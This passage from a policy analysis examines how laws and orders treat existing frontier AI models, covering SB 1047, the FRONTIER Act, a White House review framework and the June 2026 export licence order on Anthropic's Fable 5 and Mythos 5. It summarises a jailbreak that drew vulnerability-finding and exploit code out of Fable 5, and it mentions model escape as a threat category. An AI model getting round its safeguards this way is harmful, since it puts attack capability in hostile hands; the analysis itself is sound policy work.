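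Neither state requires developers to get approval to keep offering an old model, so a grandfather clause is less necessary than it would be under a ban or a licensing rule. Publishing a framework that covers five models costs little more than publishing one that covers two, whereas withdrawing three models could lose a company many of its customers.

### An exemption that developers could claim for themselves

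An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have imposed heavier duties, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. A spring 2024 version let a developer avoid most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". The developer had to determine with reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modification. It then had to certify this to a new state agency under penalty of perjury.

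Under SB 1047, a developer could have claimed an exemption before training a model or after testing the finished one. One way to qualify before training would have been to show that the model would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that was already exempt, and would be no more capable in general. As with FDA clearance, small differences could have added up over a chain of comparisons. The bill would have limited this drift by requiring each exempt model to be no more capable than the one it was compared with, provided that the benchmarks measured the right abilities.

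A self-certified exemption is quick and relies on the people who know the model best. It also spares developers of plainly harmless models from procedures written for dangerous ones. But it has the same weakness that P3CO had in pathogen research, because the company that wanted to release a model would have judged for itself whether the full rules applied. The company would also have had to predict abilities that developers often discover only after training.

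The bill protected developers that made a good-faith mistake if they reported it within 30 days of discovering it and stopped operating the model until they complied. That encouraged honest reporting, but developers could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. Legislators later removed the exemption, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill in September 2024.

### The White House framework and open-weight models

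In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework under which they can voluntarily submit a model for government review for up to 30 days before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so the details come from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it.

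The framework excludes all open-weight models, whether the developer is American or foreign, and states that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. Closed models already on sale also fall outside it, because the review takes place before release. The government can still act against particular released models by other means, as it did in June 2026 when it imposed a licence requirement on two of them.

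Supporters of the exclusion argue that the review doesn't suit open models. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) says that open models have different lifecycles and security properties, and warns that identical treatment would "create paperwork without producing equal protection". Keeping a model in a secure room for a month improves security less if anyone can download it the next day. Government experts can also test the model without the developer's permission once its weights are public.

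A voluntary scheme would also miss many of the open models that worry officials most. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. The framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek. If only American developers of open models submitted to review, the process might delay them relative to Chinese competitors and reduce the overall danger only slightly.

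The case against excluding open models from review is that an open release cannot be undone. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can block certain requests or withdraw the model, but it can do neither for weights that people have already downloaded. The government can learn what dangers an open model poses by testing it after release, but by then it is too late to prevent the release. Review before release is therefore worth more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The argument about lifecycles is a better reason to review open models differently than to exempt them.

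Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that some observers think the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Critics could argue that it also gives developers an incentive to release models openly. That incentive is weak while the review is voluntary, because the developer of a closed model can decline it. It would become much stronger if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the exclusion.

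The EU's exemption for open models is narrower than the US exclusion. It excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The US exclusion has no such limit, but it may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

### The FRONTIER Act

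Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill resembles California's law but adds outside assessment and a power to stop dangerous models. It has no grandfather clause. The table, based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists which duties and powers would apply to a frontier model released before the act and unchanged since.

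| Duty or power | Developers affected | Applies to an unchanged older model? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Large | Yes |
| Annual audit of compliance with the framework | Large | Yes |
| Summary of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Large | Yes |
| Independent assessment at least every six months | Very large | Yes |
| Report on a critical safety incident within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Yes |
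| Transparency report on the model | All frontier developers | No |
| Emergency order to suspend or restrict the model | All frontier developers | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million over the previous three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The bill therefore exempts small developers as a class from most duties, while a model's age makes little difference.

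Only the transparency report depends on whether a model is new or substantially modified. The bill defines a substantial modification as a change in how the developer deploys the model, such as releasing the weights, adding a feature or allowing users to fine-tune it, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that published the weights of a closed model from 2025 could therefore have to produce a report even if it had not changed any parameters. The Commission's one-third test, which counts only computation, would not cover that change. The Commerce Department would also have 180 days to issue criteria, so developers would not set the trigger themselves, unlike in California.

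Emergency orders are the bill's strongest power over existing models. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. Unless an order provided otherwise, it would also cover versions made by altering the model's weights, such as by fine-tuning, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

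This power is limited for open-weight models. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acts in concert with them. It probably would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights a year earlier and runs them independently. The order could stop the developer from distributing more copies, but existing copies would remain in use.

Older models could also fall outside the law over time, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If officials raised it to 10²⁷, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer count as a frontier model, and an emergency order could no longer apply to it. The bill requires officials to keep the threshold at a level that captures models posing catastrophic risk, so they should not raise it merely because newer models are larger, which does not make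 older ones safer. But the pressure to raise it will grow as more developers exceed it.

The bill also leaves some doubt about whether states could still enforce their existing laws. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A court might read "new" to mean any obligation beyond the federal ones, which would displace much of the frontier legislation in California, New York and Illinois. It might instead decide that duties already in force are not new, which would grandfather the existing state laws.

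Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a stricter law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The treatment of existing models matters much more under such a rule than under a duty to publish. If continuing to offer an old model counts as a release, its developer may have to withdraw it until testing is complete. Otherwise, models already in use do not have to be tested.

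## The 2026 licence requirement for two released AI models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two released AI models without a new law from Congress. It told Anthropic that the company needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The department sends such orders as private letters, so there may have been others that outsiders don't know about.

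### From release to suspension and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with filters that block many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic considers it better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

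The department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including US citizens.

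| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | Available again to a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| July 1 | Access returns worldwide | Wider access still under discussion with the government |

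On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote that the safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, thus became available again first, presumably because officials can vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. Four days later the department withdrew the requirement for both models. Neither step was a decision on a licence application, so neither would appear in export licence statistics.

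### How serious the flaw was

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government said that the jailbreak gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

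Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had reviewed were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, at least eight in all, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, attackers could still get every ability described in the Amazon report from other models after Fable 5 was turned off.

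But the tests come from a company that wanted its product back on sale, and they cover only one technique. The Amazon report also convinced officials that more serious jailbreaks were imminent, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, though nobody had found one for Fable 5 by June 30. That gives the officials' worry some basis, but the same risk applies to any powerful model that depends on safeguards, and it still applied when the department lifted the order.

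Accounts differ on what happened in the days before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. An administration official told Mitchell that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter only after that failed. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. These accounts are compatible if officials approved the release and then changed their minds after reading Amazon's report. The government's motives are harder to judge because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

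### A disputed legal power

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

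Neither ground clearly covers a chatbot. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet and never receive the model itself. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a few countries, whereas the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

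The order still has a legal defence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) considers the authority plausible but the facts murky. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide. The department could then use the same power again before any court has ruled on whether it is lawful.

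The order also went through fewer checks than an ordinary export licence, even though it shut down a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the other departments that advise on licence applications had not reviewed the letter and did not have to.

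Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask what standard he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them all the same way, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. Five weeks later two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would write a standard for such orders into law.

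### What Anthropic agreed to

Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that in return for the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and fix them, to alert the government to malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promises to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promises to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. The list sets no deadlines or penalties, and Anthropic says some of the cooperation was already under way.

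The most concrete change was a new filter on Fable 5. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so a user may still get a similar answer. The filter is more useful if the technique could otherwise draw out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

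Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the original safeguards, the department's suspension of the model is harder to explain. Kessler told the House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable, but outsiders cannot check that explanation without CAISI's results.

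From July 1 anyone could use Fable 5 again, but only certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other American and foreign partners. The company had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, so the restriction was partly its own choice. But officials still had a say in who could use the model after the licence requirement ended, and under this informal arrangement an organisation left off the list had no obvious way to appeal.

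### Approved partners for GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement before the general release of its GPT-5.6 model. Gold reports that, at the White House's request, OpenAI first limited the model to a small number of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown describes what is evidently the same launch, announced on June 26, but quotes the developer as saying that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. The two accounts leave unclear whether officials approved the partners or were only told who they were, which would have given them less control.

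Limiting a model before its general release is less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, because customers do not yet depend on it. A limited release also gives the organisations that defend important software time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. But companies without early access have to wait while their competitors use the model, and officials can influence which companies get access without publishing their criteria. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

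Anthropic also objects to the process. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A June 2 executive order had called for voluntary testing before release and for officials to help identify trusted partners. It led to the framework that companies saw in August. A company that expects an export order if it declines the testing is not entirely free to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

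### Whether the government backed down

Critics can argue that the government gave in to commercial pressure after 18 days. Within two days of the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked it to lift the restrictions. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, warned in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that customers would expect the government to cut off future models from OpenAI and Google too. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, notes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls send buyers to foreign alternatives. The fix also looks small for such a drastic order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes it as a single filter aimed at one technique.

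However, the government may have got what it wanted. On the day of the order, the official who spoke to Mitchell said the suspension could end within a few weeks, so a short suspension is not in itself a sign of retreat. Reinsch thought Anthropic would most likely improve its safeguards enough to satisfy officials, although he doubts that any such fix is permanent. Commercial pressure also favoured the government, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not sell its best model. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, which may mean the order made other companies more cooperative.

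The main weakness in this defence is that the condition for lifting the order seems to have changed. The official told Mitchell that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. When Lutnick lifted the order, he cited work with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and did not mention those systems. A filter against one jailbreak also does little to prevent foreign military intelligence from using the models, which was the danger named in the June 12 letter.

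The lack of a public standard is better established than the reason for the withdrawal. Christopher Padilla, an export control official under President George W. Bush, welcomed the withdrawal but warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in a LinkedIn post that CyberScoop quotes. Without a published standard, a developer cannot tell which flaw would lead to the next order.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher the more it adds to what existing tools can do, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less effort an attack takes and the easier the technique is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure. A shared scale would make orders more predictable, but someone other than the developers would need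 to do the scoring.

Dated records of the government's conditions would be the best evidence of why it withdrew the order. If officials stated their conditions before the complaints began and Anthropic then met them, the order worked as a bargaining tool, but if officials dropped conditions as the complaints grew, they backed down. Knowing what Anthropic had offered before June 12 would also help, because a promise it had already made cannot count as a gain from the order.

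CAISI's test results could show whether the new filter made Fable 5 harder to misuse in general or only blocked Amazon's technique. It also matters whether Anthropic reports malicious activity and gives officials early access to its next models, and whether the department responds if Anthropic does not. If the department found a similar flaw in a competitor's released model and demanded the same commitments, that would suggest it was applying a standard, even an unpublished one.

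## Designing exemptions for existing frontier AI models

Anthropic could turn off Fable 5 for every user on the day the order arrived, because customers used the model over the internet. A law that exempted existing frontier models would also have to cover models that people have already downloaded and models that a company has never released, and rules written for guns and boilers offer only partial guidance.

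### How models differ from guns, plants and gases

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. A closed stock of machine guns shrinks as owners break or lose them, but weights do not wear out, and a company can run more copies whenever demand rises. A company that runs 1,000 copies on the cut-off date and doubles the number every six months will be running 16,000 two years later, though a register of exempt models would still list only one model.

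Officials can find a power plant and order its owner to close it, but nobody has a list of everyone who has downloaded a model's weights.

An exempt model can also help to produce new ones. Its developer, or anyone else with the weights, can fine-tune it. Training a different model on its answers, called distillation, passes on some of its abilities without copying the weights. The exemptions for old chemicals and medical devices allowed similar growth, but manufacturers still needed factories to achieve it.

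A model's capabilities depend on the software around it, even when its weights are fixed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's newest model, released in September 2026, on a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model scored 62.7% with standard software, which carried forward only the notes the model saved. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. The gap was wider at a low-effort setting, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

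A model's performance can also jump after its release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this happening with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark consists of puzzles with fixed rules, so the gain on dangerous tasks could be much smaller. But a regulator who tested an exempt model only once, with simple software, could badly underestimate what it can do.

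### Whether exempt models soon stop mattering

Supporters of a generous exemption can argue that AI improves too fast for old models to matter. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports on an index of AI ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, a model with a two-year exemption would spend most of that time behind newer ones.

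Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months. Either way, someone will probably have published weights as capable as today's best hosted model long before a two-year exemption ends, and turning off the hosted model would then achieve little.

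But this argument assumes that companies will keep releasing new models. They would under a law that only required testing. Stricter rules for new models would keep the exempt ones important for longer, much as costly rules for new coal plants kept old ones running. A law that stopped companies from training anything stronger would leave the exempt models at the frontier for as long as it lasted.

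A model also keeps its abilities after a rival overtakes it. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, but it only matches the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 still turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The browser's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

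Newer models can make an older one less dangerous if defenders use them well. Software companies that find and repair flaws first leave fewer for attackers. The Firefox result shows a limit, since the repairs revealed the flaws before users had the update. Defences against biological weapons probably improve more slowly, so an old model that could help someone make such a weapon would stay dangerous for longer.

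The continued share can therefore fall without any fall in risk. Suppose exempt models do all of a country's AI work on the cut-off date, and total AI work then quadruples every year while the exempt models do the same amount as before. Their share falls to 25% after one year and about 6% after two, but they can still do as much harm as before. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world's stock.

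### Which models count as existing

A legislature has to choose both a cut-off date and the event that must happen by then. If a model must be on the market by the date, as under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, companies have a reason to release it early, with less testing than they had planned. The rush before the 1994 gun ban only increased the number of exempt guns, but a rush of AI releases could also make each exempt model more dangerous. If training must be finished by the date, companies have less reason to hurry a release. But the exemption then includes models that no outsider has seen, and a company could stop a training run just before the date and continue it later as fine-tuning.

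An earlier cutoff date, like the one New Orleans chose for its pushcart vendors, would remove most of the incentive to rush to qualify. Delaying the date would quickly enlarge the exempt group. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will rise from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. At that rate, the exempt group would nearly double with each year of delay after 2027.

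American developers have had plenty of warning. The FRONTIER Act's lead sponsor hoped for a hearing in November 2026 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But divided government leaves the timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). An early cut-off date is hard on a developer that lawfully spends $100 million or more on a model after that date but before the law passes, though lawmakers could give it a few months to obtain a licence.

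Officials then need a way to tell an exempt model from a new one. Developers could register a hash, a short code that a program computes from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a company could not pass off a new model as an old one, as importers could do with new magazines that carried no markings. The regulator would not need to store the weights, which would be a target for theft.

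A drawback of registration is that the hash also changes when a developer corrects a minor fault or compresses the model to run on smaller computers, so each version would need its own entry. Since a hash identifies only the weights, the entry should also record the tools, settings and safeguards that the developer uses with them.

Hosted, open-weight and internal models need different exemption terms, because a developer keeps control of a hosted model but not of weights that others have downloaded. An internal model has few users, but they may be the people building its successor. If a grandfather clause exempted every finished model for every purpose, a company could release an internal model years later without review. Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting only the kind of use that was under way on the cut-off date.

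Lenient terms for open models, such as their exclusion from the White House framework, could encourage companies to publish weights just before the deadline. This is another reason to set the deadline early.

### What ends or limits the exemption

Most existing modification triggers depend on how much computation is used for further training. The table applies three thresholds to a model originally trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The figures for SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, come from *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

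| Rule | Threshold for further training | Share of the original computation |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines | One-third of the original | 33% |
| SB 1047, final version | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | 15% |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | 10²³ operations | 0.05% |

The thresholds differ so much partly because they have different effects. Passing the first makes another firm responsible for a new model, and passing the second would have made the fine-tuned version subject to California's bill in its own right. The third caps further training of models that predate the agreement.

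All three share a weakness, which *Legal Considerations* describes as using one proxy for another. They use computation as a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Computation also becomes a worse proxy over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, two years from now 10²³ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²³ today.

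Testing a model's abilities could catch gains that a count of operations misses, such as those from new software. The developer would have to submit the model for retesting after any substantial change to its weights, tools or settings. But tests are slow and open to dispute, and a strict retesting rule could discourage repairs, as New Source Review discouraged Detroit Edison from using better turbine blades. Lawmakers could let developers make safety fixes immediately and have the results tested afterwards. They could also specify that a model trained on an exempt model's answers counts as new, so that it could not inherit the exemption the way a medical device can. However, officials may struggle to prove where the new model's training data came from.

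Regulators could limit the spread of an exempt model by capping the number of chips a company uses to run it and lowering the cap each year, as governments did with methyl bromide. This would do most to prevent harm that takes many copies working at once, such as large-scale automated hacking or AI research, but would do little to prevent harm from a single dangerous answer. Customers would also pay more or wait longer for a useful product. For open-weight models, the cap would constrain only large users because, according to Epoch AI, models that fit on consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year.

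A sunset date prevents an exemption from lasting for decades by default. It can be fixed, which is predictable but may force a harmless model out of use, or depend on a condition, such as passing a safety test. Choosing the condition is hard. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that it is still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax limits on AI development.

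The exemption must also end before the rule does. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a June 2026 House discussion draft that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and undergo audits, but those duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Without renewal, a model exempted for three years would never have had to comply.

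### Who refers, who reviews and what they publish

A developer learns before anyone else that its model has changed, so it will usually decide whether to refer the model for review. Pathogen research shows the weakness of leaving referral to people who want the work to continue. Independent evaluators with regular access to the company, or random audits of models it did not refer, would reduce the problem but require more staff and less secrecy.

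Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that relies on such evaluators. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model's release or use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other agency could suspend a model.

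That procedure would spare developers another surprise like the June 2026 order, but it would require an evaluator, a department and a judge to act in turn. The threshold is also high, since the model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from the developer's control. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in where that threshold is set.

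Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers government review, arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to review a model, and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That protects companies from the long waits that exporters complain about, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default. Lawmakers face the same choice when an exemption is about to expire, because they must decide whether the model can stay in use if the government's decision is late.

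Publishing the name, conditions and end date of every exemption would let outsiders check whether the exempt group was shrinking. They would also need the number of models referred, refused and still undecided. The government has not provided the equivalent figures for the presidential pollution exemptions. The reviewer would have to withhold some test results, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help people misuse it.

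### One clause applied to three models

Suppose that in May 2027 Congress forbids anyone to train, offer or run a frontier model without a licence from July 1. The law exempts models whose training had finished by January 1, 2027, on these terms:

1. The developer registers a hash of the weights by July 1, with dated evidence that they existed on the cut-off date.
2. The exemption covers only the kind of use under way on the cut-off date, and the developer may not increase the computing power it devotes to running the model.
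3. The exemption ends if further training exceeds 1% of the original computation in total, or if a tester finds that any change has added a dangerous ability.
4. It expires on January 1, 2029.

The figures are only illustrative. The table shows how the clause would treat three imaginary models.

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations | 4 × 10²⁶ operations |
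| Use on January 1, 2027 | Sold over the internet | Thousands of people have the weights | Company staff write code with it |
| What happens next | Developer fine-tunes it every quarter with 5 × 10²³ operations | A stranger removes its safeguards with 10²¹ operations | Company wants to sell it in August 2027 |
| Effect on the exemption | Ends with the fifth round, in early 2028 | Ends for the altered copy, if a tester ever sees it | Does not cover the sale, which needs a licence |
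| On January 1, 2029 | Would have expired anyway | Developer and hosting firms stop, but private copies remain | Internal use needs a licence |

The clause works best for the hosted model. Because the 1% limit applies to the total of all further training, the developer cannot avoid it by dividing one large update into many small ones. The limit on computing power also stops the developer from expanding the service under the exemption. If new software made the model much more capable, a tester could end the exemption even though the weights had not changed.

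For the open-weight model, the clause mostly controls companies. Removing the safeguards takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to exceed the 1% limit, and officials can enforce the law against the stranger only if someone discovers what he did. They could still stop cloud providers from offering the model and watch for anyone who uses large numbers of chips to train it further, but they would have to accept that many private copies will keep running after 2029.

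If the exemption had required release by the cut-off date, the company would have had a reason to put its internal model on sale in December 2026. Under this clause, rushing the release would gain it only the right to keep selling the model, though that right may still be worth a great deal. An earlier date would reduce the temptation to rush. Officials would also depend on the company's own records to confirm when training ended, and an inspector would have to check that staff were not running far more copies than before. Any successor they trained with the model's help would need a licence.

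### What proposals would do with existing models

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was preparing a licensing plan for frontier AI that combined a grandfather clause with a fast waiver. The group intended to exempt open models that people could already download, because withdrawing them was impossible, and to prevent new open releases from advancing the frontier. It defined frontier AI broadly because developers cannot predict a model's exact abilities before training. It therefore included a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly not dangerous. The safety of this waiver would have depended on the test for "clearly not dangerous". The group also planned lower tiers whose developers would only have to report.

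Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a much stricter rule. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, because nobody can stop them from running open weights, but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 in total) would have to be in monitored buildings, so that inspectors could check that companies were running old models and not training new ones.

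The draft therefore lets people keep using existing models but not improve them. This is easier to enforce than a recall, but it depends on the old models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warn that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, and that this is much harder to verify. Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra appeared after that judgment, so negotiators would have to reassess it.

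Proposals in Congress cover new models in more detail than existing ones. The table lists five of these proposals and a new Illinois law. Its sources are Biometric Update, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), MeriTalk, Baker Botts and National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

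| Proposal or law | Main requirement | Unchanged model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Government testing before deployment | Depends on whether continued use counts as deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer must be able to shut a model down on government order | Appears to be covered |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before first release or after substantial modification | Appears to need no review |
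| Sanders–Casar plan | Permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence | Covered only if it meets the definition |
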